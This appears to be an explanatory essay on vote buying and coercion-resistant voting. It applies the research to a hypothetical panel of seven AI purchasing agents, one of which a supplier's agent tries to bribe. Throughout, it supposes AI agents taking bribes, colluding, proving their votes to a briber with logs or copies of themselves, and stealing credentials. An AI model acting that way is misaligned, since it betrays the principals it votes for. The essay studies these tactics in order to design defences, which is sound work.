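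Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's home markets. A firm that breaks the agreement would gain 10 if demand in its rival's market is strong and 2 if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. The rival would notice the lost customers and retaliate, costing the firm 7. A firm that knows the level of demand cheats when it is strong, since 10 is more than 7. A firm that does not know expects to gain only 6 from cheating, so it keeps to the agreement. If the rival could not detect the cheating, it would not retaliate, and the firm would cheat whatever it knew about demand.

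Both findings can be true because information about what members have done helps a cartel punish cheating, as in Denmark, while information about what they could gain makes cheating more tempting. The same sales figures may contain both kinds of information, so their net effect depends on the market. MIT News (2018) reports that in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, transparency is associated with collusion particularly in volatile markets, and that Wolitzky still wants a thorough account of when transparency helps cartels and when it hinders them.

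A cartel that rigged public tenders in the Japanese town of Kumatori also used secrecy to discourage its members from defecting. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner found in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* that the firm chosen to win could randomize its bid and hide it from the others when it feared a defection. If the others know that the chosen firm will bid 95, any of them can take the contract by bidding 94. If they know only that the bid will be between 85 and 95, a bid of 94 will probably lose, and a defector has to bid below 85 to be sure of winning.

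In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), competing firms use an outside pricing algorithm that observes demand or costs and shares only the information that will maximise their joint profit. The firms profit most when the algorithm discloses the state of the market up to a certain level and conceals it above that level. Hiding all information from agents is therefore not a reliable way to prevent collusion. A regulator would want firms to know little about one another's past prices, but might want them to know when undercutting would be profitable.

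### What carries over to software agents

The coercers in these studies turned to whatever they could still observe or punish, and a software agent could do the same. If the company in the purchasing example hid its agents' votes but published which of them had voted, the supplier's agent could pay the legal agent to abstain. The company could prevent this by making every agent vote or by hiding abstentions too. A supplier could also have a hold over a department that depends on it for something hard to replace, much as the Chilean landlords had over their workers. The department would have much to lose, even though its agent has no job or home of its own.

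A briber who deals with the same voters repeatedly could get around secrecy. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* describes a broker who pays bribed voters again only if the candidate's total reaches a set threshold. The broker doesn't need to see individual votes, but does need results for small groups, and a panel of seven agents is a very small group. The voters must also care about future payments. An agent that starts every task with no record of earlier ones may not, unless its principal keeps that record and tells it to protect the relationship with the briber.

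A company might hope to make bribery harder by adding more voting agents, which costs much less than adding people. *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (Vardy and Morgan, 2007) finds that a larger body is harder to buy when there is only one buyer, but may be easier to buy when several compete. The voters in the paper also make separate decisions, whereas seven agents that run on the same language model might all respond to an offer in the same way. A briber that found an offer one of them would accept could then use it on the rest.

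Fear and social norms are the least certain to carry over to AI agents. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* (Ascencio and Chang, 2024) reports a survey experiment in Mexico in which receiving goods from a candidate reduced voters' confidence that their ballot was secret. People may reason that nobody would pay for a vote without some way to check it. A language model might draw the same conclusion from being offered a bribe, or it might rely on a description of the voting system, and evidence from human voters cannot show which. Norms may also change at a different speed in agents. Aidt and Jensen describe deference to landlords declining over decades as people moved to cities and spent longer at school, whereas a developer can change how an agent responds to pressure with a single update.

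## How can a voter check the count and still have nothing to show a buyer?

If the company counted its agents' votes in private and announced only the result, the votes would stay secret, but everyone else would have to trust the result, and whoever counted the votes could decide the purchase. Cryptographers want voters to be able to check the count without being able to show anyone how they voted. Jonker and colleagues note that absolute privacy, in which no information leaks, cannot coexist with verifiability, because checking a result requires some information about the votes. A design can at best let people check the count while giving a coercer almost no information beyond the result.

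### Why an encrypted ballot is a receipt

Many electronic designs use a *bulletin board*, a public record that anyone can read and add to but nobody can erase. Each voter encrypts her choice, signs the encrypted ballot and posts it. After voting ends, a group of servers called a *mix network* shuffles the ballots and re-encrypts them, which changes how they look but not the votes inside. Nobody can then match the shuffled ballots to the originals. The authorities decrypt the votes and publish proofs that the shuffle and decryption were done correctly. A voter can find her own ballot on the board (*individual verifiability*), and anyone can check that the result matches the posted ballots (*universal verifiability*).

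Other people cannot read a voter's ballot on the board, but she can prove what is in it. Encryption software mixes a random number into each ballot, since otherwise anyone could encrypt every option and see which one matched. In Keeler and Smyth's example, which uses unrealistically small numbers, a vote for option 2 with the random number 3 becomes the pair (10, 12). A vote for option 1 with the same random number would become (10, 7). Suppose option 1 means approval and the legal agent posts (10, 7). It can then tell the supplier's agent that its random number was 3. The supplier's agent encrypts option 1 with that number, gets (10, 7) and knows that the legal agent approved, because no refusal could have produced that pair.

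The supplier's agent could also arrange its proof in advance. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson point out in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005) that a coercer can encrypt the vote he wants, have the voter sign the ballot, and then check that it appears on the board. The mix network does not prevent this, because the coercer checks the ballot before it goes into the mix. He can also demand the voter's private signing key and test it against her public key.

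### Attacks that need no receipt

Receipt-free designs take away the voter's evidence of how she voted. For example, an authority can re-encrypt her ballot with a random number she never learns. It can then give her a designated-verifier proof that her vote is unchanged, which convinces her but nobody she might show it to.

Such designs are easy to get wrong. Juels and colleagues report that other researchers found that the 1994 protocol of Tuinstra and Benaloh was not receipt-free, and that the cryptographer Tatsuaki Okamoto found the same flaw in his own protocol. They also explain why the three tactics mentioned earlier (random voting, forced abstention and taking over a voter's credentials) succeed even when a design is receipt-free.

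A random ballot helps the coercer even if neither he nor the voter knows which option it contains, because it replaces the vote she would have cast. If the legal agent meant to refuse, a random vote gives the supplier an even chance of approval.

A coercer can enforce an order to abstain because most receipt-free designs identify voters publicly, to show that only eligible people took part.

Juels and colleagues use the term *simulation* for a coercer voting with the voter's keys. In the designs they examined, the coercer can verify that a key is genuine, so the voter cannot protect herself by handing over a false one.

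### A game between a coercer and a voter

Juels and colleagues define coercion resistance through a game that starts with a fair coin toss. Depending on the outcome, the voter either obeys the coercer by giving him her real key and not voting, or evades him by giving him a fake key and casting her own ballot. The coercer can use the key however he likes. He watches the bulletin board, sees the result and guesses how the coin landed.

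A voting system is coercion-resistant if a coercer can guess whether a voter obeyed him hardly any better than someone who sees only the result. He may still be able to tell, because the result can show that she disobeyed, as it does when the candidate he ordered her to support gets no votes.

The game measures the same distinguishing advantage, p − q, as the incentive model. A coercer who guesses "obeyed" whenever he sees a favourable signal is right with probability 1/2 + (p − q)/2, which is 100% with open votes and 55% with the weak hint from the earlier example.

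Küsters, Truderung and Vogt turned this into a graded definition in 2010, adding the probabilities that Küsters and Truderung had left out. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, restate it as two conditions on the voter's counter-strategy. If she follows the strategy, her intended vote must be counted with near certainty. The coercer's ability to tell whether she followed the strategy or obeyed must stay within a bound δ between 0 and 1.

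If the distinguishing advantage is at most δ, no bribe below c/δ can work, so a company could compare c/δ with what a supplier might gain from a sale. The company could not reduce δ to zero, because even an ideal system reveals the result, and on a panel of seven each agent's vote is mixed with only six others.

"Obedience" here means that the voter passes messages between the coercer and the voting system and does whatever the coercer says. Küsters and Truderung showed that finding a counter-strategy for this one case is often enough, since a coercer can issue any other order through such a voter. They also recommend that the designers of a voting system specify the counter-strategy, so that voters know how to defend themselves. A developer could include it in an AI agent's instructions.

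Cryptographers have not settled on one definition of coercion resistance. Haines and Smyth (2019), in *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, examined four, including the 2005 and 2010 versions, and judged three unsuitable. The fourth required burdensome calculations to apply. A company that buys a "coercion-resistant" system should therefore ask which definition it meets and with what δ.

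### Voting with a fake credential

Juels and colleagues also designed a protocol to meet their definition. It gives every voter a secret *credential* and lets her make fake ones that look just as valid. In the purchasing example, the protocol would work as follows.

1. *Registration.* The company's registrar sends the legal agent a long random number, its credential, over a channel that nobody else can tap. The registrar then publishes the agent's name beside an encrypted copy of the credential. The supplier's agent sees the name and the encrypted copy but cannot decrypt it.
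2. *Faking.* The supplier's agent demands the credential. The legal agent makes up another random number and hands that over. The supplier's agent cannot test it, because encrypting the same number twice gives different results.
3. *Casting.* The legal agent encrypts its vote and its real credential and posts both anonymously. The supplier's agent posts an approval with the fake credential. It can see its own ballot and the others on the board, but no names.
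4. *Removing duplicates.* The officials who count the votes, called talliers, compare the encrypted credentials in pairs and keep one ballot for each credential. Their test reveals only whether two encrypted numbers are the same. The supplier's agent sees which ballots they remove as duplicates.
5. *Mixing.* The talliers shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots, and do the same to the published list of credentials. The supplier's agent loses track of its ballot.
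6. *Blind comparison.* The talliers test each shuffled ballot against the shuffled list and discard any whose credential is not on it. The supplier's agent sees how many ballots they discard, but not whose.
7. *Tally.* The talliers decrypt the votes that remain, and the supplier's agent sees the result.

The talliers have to mix the ballots before they check the credentials. If they checked first, the supplier's agent would see its own ballot fail and know that the credential was fake. The number of discarded ballots could also reveal this. If the talliers discard exactly one ballot, and the supplier's agent knows that nobody else cast an invalid one, the discarded ballot must be its own. Juels and colleagues suggest that voters, authorities or even outsiders add invalid ballots to hide the agent's ballot. In a vote among seven agents, the company would probably have to add them itself.

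Each ballot also needs a proof that it contains a valid option. Without one, a coercer could order a vote for a made-up option, such as a random string of letters, and look for it in the result. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in candidates for this reason.

The protocol is slow because the work grows with the square of the number of voters. Ten ballots require 45 comparisons, but a million require about 500 billion. That is too slow for a national election, though it would be fast enough for a panel of seven agents. The protocol also has a weakness that took almost two decades to emerge. Qiao and colleagues report that in 2024 Cortier, Gaudry and Yang found a statistical attack that exploits information leaked when people vote more than once. Their repair makes the count even slower.

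An AI agent could store a long random number more easily than a person can, but it would also have to lie about the number. An agent trained never to deceive anyone might hand over its real credential when asked. It might instead refuse to answer, but if agents that had accepted the bribe answered freely, refusing would reveal that it had not accepted.

### Voting again and changing keys

*Revoting* lets a voter replace a coerced ballot with a later one, without needing fake credentials. According to *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025), Estonia is the only country that uses revoting in its electronic elections, and it gives up end-to-end verifiability to do so. A coercer can defeat revoting by waiting until just before voting closes, or by keeping the voter's identity card until the election is over.

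The voter must also be able to hide that she has voted again. In the DeVoS protocol, a trusted party re-encrypts the ballots of everyone who did not vote in a given round, so a coercer cannot tell a new ballot from a re-encrypted old one. Qiao and colleagues note that this protects voters who want to resist but does not stop a voter from selling her vote. They add that another revoting protocol, VoteAgain, turned out to have flawed assumptions. Both protocols require a period free of coercion at the end of the vote.

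Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related method, usually called MACI, in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (2019). A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. Charbonnet explains in *A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0* that votes on a blockchain are normally public, so voters can easily prove their choice to a briber. Some bribers openly invite voters to join a pool, vote as instructed and share the rewards.

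In MACI, each voter has a registered key and sends encrypted messages to an operator through the blockchain. A message can contain a vote or replace the voter's key with a new one. *Anonymization in MACI* describes how the operator processes the messages in order and ignores any with an invalid signature. When voting ends, the operator publishes the result with a proof that it processed every message correctly. The proof does not reveal the messages' contents.

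Suppose the legal agent sends a message in the morning that changes its key. In the afternoon it sends an approval signed with the old key and shows the supplier's agent everything about this second message. The supplier's agent can confirm that the second message contains an approval, but it can't tell whether the old key was still valid. This works only if the supplier's agent doesn't know about the morning message, since otherwise it could demand to see that one too. It also fails if the supplier's agent gets the key first and changes it, which locks the legal agent out.

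The operator sees every vote, so voters have to trust it not to help a briber. In *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues state that a dishonest operator can break the protection against collusion but can't censor votes or tamper with the count. They also assume that each member controls exactly one key, which some other system has to ensure. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes a change that would hide voters' identities even from a dishonest operator, though the protection against collusion would still depend on the operator's honesty.

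| Method | How the voter escapes | When she needs privacy | Whom she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake credentials | Gives the coercer an invalid credential | At registration and at some point during voting | The registrar and a majority of the talliers |
| Revoting | Replaces the coerced ballot | After the coercion and before voting closes | In DeVoS, the party that re-encrypts ballots |
| Key change (MACI) | Makes the key she shows invalid | Before the coercer can change the key | The operator |

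MACI might suit a company's own vote, because the company could act as operator and already has an interest in stopping bribes. But the employee or agent running the count would then be the obvious target for a bribe, and a supplier that succeeded could learn how all seven agents had voted.

### What voters have to give up

Besides good cryptography, fake credentials require an anonymous channel for ballots, because a coercer who can see who has voted can force people to abstain. Juels and colleagues suggest that voters could get this anonymity by using public computers or a mix network. They also assume that the coercer acts from a distance and does not watch the voter all the time.

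The voter needs privacy at registration too. A coercer who sees her receive the credential can vote in her place. If she can keep a verifiable record of the exchange, she can prove later which credential is real, so the system has to make her erase the record or use designated-verifier proofs. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) argued in an earlier version of *TRIP* that remote registration cannot provide this privacy, since a coercer could stand beside the voter. Someone other than the voter has to enforce it, so in practice people have to register in person.

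A company may find this easier with AI agents than a government does with people. It could start each agent on its own machines and issue the credential before the agent has any contact with suppliers. But the agent might still have a log of receiving the credential, which it could show suppliers later. Whether the company can prevent that depends on how it runs the agent.

The registrar must also be honest, because a registrar that leaks credentials exposes every voter to coercion, and one that uses them itself can change the result. Civitas, a system based on the 2005 protocol, divides this trust among several registrars who each supply part of the credential, but every voter then has to deal with several officials.

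### A kiosk that prints real and fake credentials

Votegral, an online voting system by Merino and colleagues, registers voters at a kiosk in a private booth. Its registration system, TRIP, prints real and fake credentials on paper. The difficulty is that the voter has to learn which one is real without being able to prove it to anyone else.

The solution relies on an *interactive zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Jonker and colleagues give the example of convincing a colour-blind friend that two billiard balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks you which he did. If the balls were identical, you would be right only half the time, and you would have about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row. The friend is convinced because he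 chose the swaps himself and you couldn't have known them in advance. But a film of the session would not convince anyone else, since the two of you could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

TRIP uses the order of events in the same way. To make a real credential, the kiosk first prints a code that commits it to one part of the proof. The voter then picks an envelope from a large supply and scans the random code printed on it, which serves as a challenge, and the kiosk prints its response. To make a fake credential, the voter scans the envelope before the kiosk prints its code, so the kiosk can construct a false proof to fit the challenge. The finished papers look alike, and only the voter saw which code came first.

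A voter can make as many fake credentials as she likes, within reason. If a coercer demands three fakes and the real one, she can make four fakes and hand those over. Voters who aren't being coerced don't have to trust the kiosk if they know the correct order of steps and insist on it. Coerced voters still have to trust the registrar not to tell the coercer which credential is real.

Merino and colleagues found that the machine takes between 15.8 and 19.7 seconds, depending on the hardware, to complete a registration that includes one real and one fake credential. This excludes the time a person would need to handle the papers. Counting a million votes would take about 25 hours, compared with 27 for the Swiss Post system, which has no protection against coercion. They estimated that Civitas would need 1,768 years for the same count.

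In a test of TRIP with 150 people, 83% created a real credential and used it in a mock vote. About one in six did not, which would be a serious problem in an election. When the kiosk misbehaved, 47% of those who had received security education noticed and reported it, compared with 10% of those who had not. Even at 10%, the chance of deceiving 50 voters without a report is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

That calculation assumes that each voter's chance of noticing is independent of the others', which might not be true for agents that ran on the same language model. Agents would also need a different kind of booth. Officials can ask people to leave their phones outside, but an agent's own log might record the order in which the codes appeared, and a trustworthy copy of that log would be a receipt the agent could show a buyer.

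### Why one private moment is not enough

Loki, a revoting protocol that Giustolisi and colleagues published in 2024, was meant to make coercion resistance more convenient. Voters did not have to store a secret credential, and the moment of privacy they needed could come at any time during voting, even before the coercion. Qiao and colleagues found two ways to attack Loki.

Loki keeps a public record of encrypted ballots for each voter. A trusted server adds extra ballots to the record so that a coercer cannot tell when the voter casts one. With each new ballot, the voter includes an encrypted list of the positions of those she cast freely. For example, if she cast the first and third ballots in her record, the correct list is 1 and 3. Under coercion she gives a wrong list, and the server ignores the ballot.

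The coercer can try to guess the right list. A record of m ballots allows at most 2^m lists, so a short record leaves few to try. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95% of online voters voted only once. If the server imitated that behaviour, as Loki's designers recommended, 84% of records would contain fewer than three ballots. A coercer with time for three attempts would then succeed at least 80.5% of the time. The server would treat the coercer's ballot as genuine, and the voter could not correct it without guessing the coercer's list.

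The other attack forces voters to abstain. The server adds at least one ballot to every record, so a record with only one shows that the voter cast none herself. This leak is particularly useful to a briber because it confirms that the voter obeyed.

Qiao and colleagues prove that a large class of protocols must either restrict when the private moment can come or rely on a secret agreed in advance. A longer record or a better imitation of voters would not remove this limit. The theorem covers protocols in which a voter's last valid ballot counts and the authorities use a signal in each ballot to decide whether it is valid. Qiao and colleagues believe that these conditions hold for all known protocols designed to resist coercion.

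In the proof, a coercer has taken the voter's signing key. If she shares no other secret with the authorities, he can produce any signal that she could. If a new ballot easily replaces an old one, he waits for her to vote and then votes himself. If replacing a ballot is difficult, he votes first and she cannot undo his vote. Her chance to vote in private may come before or after the coercion, so the designers cannot protect her in both cases.

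Qiao and colleagues repaired Loki by giving each voter a random credential at registration, much as Juels and colleagues had done. At each time step, their server also adds a ballot to the record of every voter who did not cast one, so the length of a record reveals nothing. The repaired protocol counts votes faster than the repaired version of the 2005 protocol, but voters have to trust the server more, because it sees their credentials unencrypted.

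An AI agent would also need such a secret, and would have to keep it where a coercer could not copy it. The legal agent could still deceive a supplier that had obtained its signing key by giving it a fake credential. But if the supplier obtained a full copy of the agent's memory, it would also have the real credential and could do anything the agent could.

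## What do published results reveal about individual choices?

Even if the legal agent keeps its credential secret and the talliers make no mistakes, the company still has to announce a result, and the supplier will at least find out whether it has made a sale. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* points out that definitions of coercion resistance usually leave this leak aside.

### Small groups and lopsided counts

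A unanimous count reveals every vote. If seven agents vote independently and each is equally likely to approve or refuse, they will be unanimous one time in 64. If each has a 90% chance of approving, they will be unanimous 48% of the time. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same contract would probably agree even more often.

Unanimity is rare in large groups. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) studied the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.1 million people voted. Results by precinct would have exposed at least one choice made by each of 19 voters. The county also breaks its results down by voting method, which raised the number to 1,088. Releasing every anonymous ballot would have raised it to 3,492, or 0.17% of voters. Most of these people had cast rare types of ballot, which put them in very small groups.

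Some American states hide detailed results for groups of fewer than five, ten or thirty voters, and Germany merges precincts with fewer than fifty. Every one of these thresholds except five would prevent a company from publishing the vote count of a seven-agent panel.

If a vote ends six to one, the lone dissenter can infer how everyone else voted. The supplier's agent could offer to buy this information, but in a receipt-free system the dissenter could not prove that it cast the dissenting vote.

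The number of votes can also reveal whether an agent voted. Juels and colleagues describe a coercer who knows that a hundred other people will vote. He orders his target to abstain and then checks whether the total is 101. The supplier's agent could do the same to one member of a panel of seven if it knew the other six would vote.

### Ballots that work as signatures

A voter who ranks ten candidates can put the coercer's favourite first and still order the other nine in 362,880 ways. The coercer can therefore give each voter a different order and look for it among the published ballots. An unusual order of unpopular candidates is unlikely to appear by chance. This method is often called the Italian attack, after a practice once common in Sicily. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) explains that Australia is particularly exposed because its voters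 rank many candidates.

A company would create the same problem if it had its agents rank ten suppliers and then published the anonymous rankings. Publishing the agents' anonymous reasons could be worse, since a bribed agent could include a phrase it had agreed on with the briber.

Publishing only totals prevents most of this, but if a candidate gets zero votes, anyone ordered to vote for that candidate is still exposed as having disobeyed. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) points out that a coercer can take votes away from his main opponent by ordering people to vote for a candidate who might otherwise get none. The paper's remedy is to reveal only a random sample of the ballots, so that the absence of a vote for that candidate doesn't prove disobedience. This works better in large elections, because when a panel splits four to three, leaving out a single ballot can turn the result into a tie.

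### Paying for the result

The supplier can also promise the legal department a credit if the purchase goes ahead, no matter who voted for it. The supplier then doesn't need to learn how the legal agent voted.

Suppose each of the other six agents is equally likely to approve or refuse. The legal agent decides the outcome only if exactly three of them approve, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations. The purchase goes ahead in 42 of the 64 if the legal agent approves, and in 22 if it refuses. The distinguishing advantage is the difference, 20/64 or about 0.31, which is also the chance that the legal agent casts the deciding vote.

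The price of the bribe depends on what the agent objects to. If it objects to voting wrongly, it bears a cost c whenever it approves, even if the purchase fails, and the formula c/(p − q) gives a price of 3.2c. With 101 voters, the chance that the other hundred split evenly is about 0.08, so the price rises to about 12.6c.

An agent might instead care only about the outcome, and lose d if the purchase goes ahead. Under open voting, the supplier can pay the agent directly for an approval. Approving raises the probability of the purchase by 0.31, so the agent's expected loss is 0.31d, and a bribe of that size is enough. With 101 voters, a bribe of 0.08d is enough, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome.

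Under secret voting, the supplier ties the credit to the result. Approving makes the loss d and the credit b more likely by the same amount, so the agent approves if b is at least d, regardless of the number of voters.

| What the agent minds | Open, 7 voters | Secret, 7 voters | Open, 101 voters | Secret, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting wrongly | c | 3.2c | c | 12.6c |
| The purchase going ahead | 0.31d | d | 0.08d | d |

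Secrecy prevents the supplier from exploiting how little each vote matters, but the supplier can still compensate a department for the harm the purchase would do. If the sale is worth enough, the supplier can buy votes from agents that care only about the outcome, and adding voters does not raise the price of each vote. A company might therefore do better to instruct its agents to vote on the merits of a contract rather than on what their department stands to gain or lose.

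These prices also depend on how predictable the other votes are. Juels and colleagues argue that coercion resistance always relies on the coercer's uncertainty about what other voters will do. Suppose the supplier's agent and the legal agent both expect three approvals and three refusals, and are 90% confident about each. The chance that the legal agent decides the outcome rises to 0.59, and the price of an agent that minds voting wrongly falls from 3.2c to 1.7c. A supplier could try to predict the votes this way by giving the same contract to the same language model.

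### Buying a majority

A supplier usually needs several votes, and open voting can let it buy them for almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) gives the example of a developer who wants three neighbours to sell a green space they own together. Each would lose d from the sale, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than d for voting yes, but only if exactly one other neighbour also votes yes. Voting yes then costs a neighbour nothing if their vote doesn't change the outcome, and if it does, the payment more than covers their loss. All three therefore vote yes, and the developer pays nothing because no single vote was decisive.

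This offer fails if the developer cannot tell who voted yes. Dal Bó shows that if he can tie payments only to the decision, he must fully compensate a bare majority to be sure of winning. On the panel of seven, the supplier would have to promise slightly more than d to each of four agents. It could still push through a harmful purchase if, for example, the sale were worth 5d to the supplier and cost the seven departments 7d in total. The supplier would pay about 4d and still make a profit.

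Publishing the count lets the supplier tie payments to the number of yes votes. Dal Bó shows that, in committees of more than three, a briber can in theory use such payments to secure a unanimous yes at almost no cost. For each count at which the proposal would fail, the briber promises tiny sums to particular voters, so that at least one voter would gain by voting differently. Only outcomes in which the proposal passes are then stable, unless voters choose at random. Dal Bó doubts this would work in a general election, because every voter would need to know all the offers and reason carefully about them. Those obstacles might be smaller for seven AI agents, which could all receive the full list of offers in one message.

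Vardy and Morgan also treat a secret ballot as a rule that forces buyers to pay by results. They find that it works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single buyer. The supplier in the example is a single buyer unless a rival also offers credits.

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) considers a single buyer who does not know how much each panel member would lose. To guarantee success when members vote simultaneously, the buyer has to bribe at least 50% more members than the number of votes needed, which would mean at least six of the seven agents. But if the company doubled both the size of the panel and the number of approvals required, capturing the panel would cost less than twice as much.

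### Unequal votes

Counts reveal much more when some votes weigh more than others. Suppose the company gives its agents 101 votes in total, with 40 for finance, 5 for legal and an even number for each of the rest. The result is 70 to 31 in favour. Finance must have approved, because it has 40 votes and only 31 were cast against. Legal must have refused, because 31 is odd and legal is the only agent with an odd number of votes.

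Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *B-Privacy*, tested this kind of inference on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens. Most DAOs publish individual votes, so the researchers could work out votes from the totals alone and check their answers against the published votes. They first looked for members with too many tokens to have been on the losing side, then searched for combinations of members whose tokens added up exactly to the totals. Token holdings often run to 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination fits.

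Across 3,844 proposals in 31 DAOs, the vote totals revealed at least one member's vote for 81.0% of proposals and every member's vote for 29.2%. Among proposals with 45 or fewer voters, they revealed every vote for 90.1%. The only exceptions were proposals in which members with identical holdings had voted differently.

### Measuring privacy by the cost of a bribe

Breckenridge and colleagues define *B-privacy* as the smallest total bribe that gives a briber a given chance of getting the result he wants. They assume the voting system is already coercion-resistant, so the briber sees only what the organisers publish. He commits in advance to how much he will offer each voter and which published results will trigger payment. His best rule is to pay a voter whenever the published result is at least as likely if that voter voted yes as if they voted no. The voters then respond to the offers and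 to what they expect each other to do.

B-privacy is lowest when the organisers publish every vote and highest when they publish only the winner. DAO members also want to know the margin and the turnout, so the researchers tested a compromise that adds random noise to the totals but always names the true winner. The winner has to be announced separately because noise can reverse a close result. Kuriwaki and colleagues report that North Carolina adds noise to some of its election results and that its state board warns the apparent winner may not be the real one.

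The researchers set the noise so that, 95% of the time, the published total would differ from the true total by at most 10% of all voting weight. In simulations based on 2,503 proposals from 27 DAOs, this multiplied the cost of bribery by 3.5 on average. The experiments compared noisy totals with publishing every vote, although the researchers describe the result as a gain over exact totals. The gain over exact totals may be smaller. The simulations also had to assume how much each member cared about a proposal, because nobody knows this.

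Most DAOs gained much less than those in which power was widely spread. Noise that hides a small holder's vote may be too weak to hide the vote of a member with a third of the tokens. The largest gains were in four DAOs where, on average, reversing a result would have required more than ten members to change their votes. An earlier version, *B-Privacy* (2025), reported a 4.1-fold gain, but only for proposals where reversing the result would have taken at least five voters. Large holders are also the most attractive targets for a briber. In one proposal with 556 voters, the cheapest strategy was to bribe only 16 of them, even when every vote was public.

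### What a small panel should publish

The same amount of noise would do little to protect seven agents with equal votes. Ten per cent of seven votes is 0.7 of a vote, so the supplier's agent could recover the true count 88% of the time by rounding to the nearest whole number. Noise large enough to hide the count would make the published result almost useless.

The company would do better to publish only whether the purchase was approved. If the supplier also knew the vote count, it could offer the legal agent 64c for a unanimous approval. With the other six agents equally likely to vote either way, the vote would be unanimous one time in 64 if the legal agent approved. The supplier would therefore pay c on average, as it would under open voting. If it knew only the decision, it would have to offer the legal agent 3.2c for an approved purchase. It would pay in 42 cases out of 64, which averages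 2.1c.

The company cannot hide the decision itself from a supplier that is waiting for an order, but it can look for payments tied to that decision by checking whether any department receives a credit after the purchase.

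## Can a software agent be kept from proving what it did?

If the company publishes only the decision, the supplier's agent learns little about the legal agent's vote, but it may still learn the vote from the legal agent itself. Voting booths work for people because officials can keep cameras out and nobody can inspect a voter's memory afterwards. A software agent's memory, however, is data that whoever runs the agent can read, copy and store.

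### Evidence a person would not leave

A program gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs, unless it uses random numbers. If the legal agent hands over its program, its instructions and the contract it read, the supplier's agent can rerun the program and see whether it approves the contract. Language models usually generate words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a generator with a starting value, or *seed*. Anyone who has the seed can often repeat the run, although small differences between machines sometimes change the output.

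Replay proves how the agent voted only if the program and inputs are the real ones. An agent that refused approval could hand over altered instructions that lead the same program to approve. The supplier's agent would therefore seek a record from someone with less reason to lie, such as the company that hosts the model. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the records agents leave as they act, including prompts, payments, search queries, the timing of events and the steps a program took. AI companies already hold such records in indexed files, and the article calls it inevitable that someone will subpoena or sell them.

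The legal agent could also hand over a copy of itself. A copy may be more useful to a briber than a log, because the briber can question it. The supplier's agent could ask the copy about the vote in a thousand ways and compare the answers without the original ever finding out.

Unlike a human voter, a software agent has an *operator*, a person or organisation that runs it and can read or change everything it does. The operator may want to sell the agent's vote. In the purchasing example, the $1,000 credit goes to the legal department, so the department might tell its agent to approve, and might then show the supplier a recording of the whole run. The operator might also be the coercer, for instance if the supplier hosted the language model behind all seven agents.

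Some designs would reduce what a model's host can learn. *ZK API Usage Credits* describes a way to pay for a hosted model without revealing who is asking. A user might deposit $100 in digital currency and make 500 queries. The provider could confirm that someone had paid for each query, but could not link the queries to the user or to one another. The text of a query might still identify the user, as a prompt about the legal department's vote on a particular contract would.

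### What private randomness and private inputs would hide

Suppose the legal agent's vote depends partly on a random number that nobody records. Replaying the agent then shows only how likely it was to approve. This does little to prevent bribery if an honest version of the agent refuses a bad contract 95% of the time and a bribed version approves it 95% of the time. The supplier's agent can pay for running the bribed version and will usually get the approval. Paying would be pointless only if the two versions approved about equally often, but then the vote would carry almost no information about the contract.

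Private inputs can make the agent's vote harder to prove. Suppose the head of the legal department can send the agent a final instruction to approve or refuse, which overrides all its other inputs. The supplier's agent never sees this instruction, so replaying the program with the other inputs does not reveal the vote.

But the legal agent may be working with the briber, so it must also be unable to prove what the message said. If the head signs the message, the signature is a receipt. Instead, the head and the legal agent could share a secret key and use it to mark messages as genuine. The legal agent can then tell that a message came from the head, because only the two of them have the key and the legal agent didn't write the message itself. The supplier's agent can't tell from the mark which of them wrote the message, because the legal agent could have made the mark too.

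| Evidence | Effect of private randomness | Effect of a private input the agent cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, or a copy made before the vote | Hides the vote but not the odds | Hides the vote |
| Reliable logs, or a copy made after the vote | None if they record the vote | None if they record the vote or the input |
| An operator that sells or coerces | None if the operator can see the vote | Helps only if the operator can see neither the input nor the vote |

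### How hardware certifies a private act

A shared key protects the legal agent because the agent could have lied. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area inside a computer's processor, can take away an agent's ability to lie. *HOT Protocol* (2025), a design for managing cryptographic keys, lists three guarantees of such hardware: other software cannot read what happens inside it, other software cannot change what happens inside it, and the hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running (*remote attestation*).

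*Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) explains how it works. For the legal agent's vote, the steps would be as follows.

1. *Measurement.* The processor loads the voting program and computes a short fingerprint of its code. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint.
2. *Isolation.* The program runs in memory that even the computer's operating system cannot read or alter.
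3. *Output.* The program casts the vote and reports that the company's server accepted an approval from the legal department.
4. *Signature.* The hardware signs the fingerprint and the report with a key that never leaves it.
5. *Check.* The supplier's agent uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to genuine hardware. It then checks the signature and the fingerprint, and concludes that this program really did produce this report.

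The supplier's agent has to trust the manufacturer and understand what the program does, but it does not have to trust the legal agent.

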